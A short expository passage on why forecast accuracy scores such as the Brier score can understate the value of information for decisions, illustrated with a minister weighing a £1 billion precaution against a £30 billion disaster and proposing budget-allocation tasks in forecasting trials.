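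Forecast accuracy can also be a poor guide to the value of a decision. Suppose a minister can spend £1 billion on a precaution that would prevent a £30 billion disaster. She thinks the disaster is 2% likely, so the precaution is worth £0.6 billion to her and she rejects it. After reading a report, she raises her estimate to 5%, which makes the precaution worth £1.5 billion, so she buys it. If 5% is right, the report has improved her expected Brier score by (0.05 − 0.02)² = 0.0009, less than a twentieth of the difference the trial could reliably detect. In the 95% of cases where no disaster was coming, her score is slightly worse than if she had stayed at 2%.

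Other reports may help without changing any probability. One might show the minister a precaution that works equally well for £100 million, which would be worth buying even at a 2% risk. A trial could test for such benefits by asking participants to divide a budget among several policies as well as make forecasts. Someone would then have to judge how wisely they divided it, because the outcomes used to score the forecasts would only partly settle that question. For example, a minister who paid for a precaution against a 5% risk may have been right even if nothing happened.
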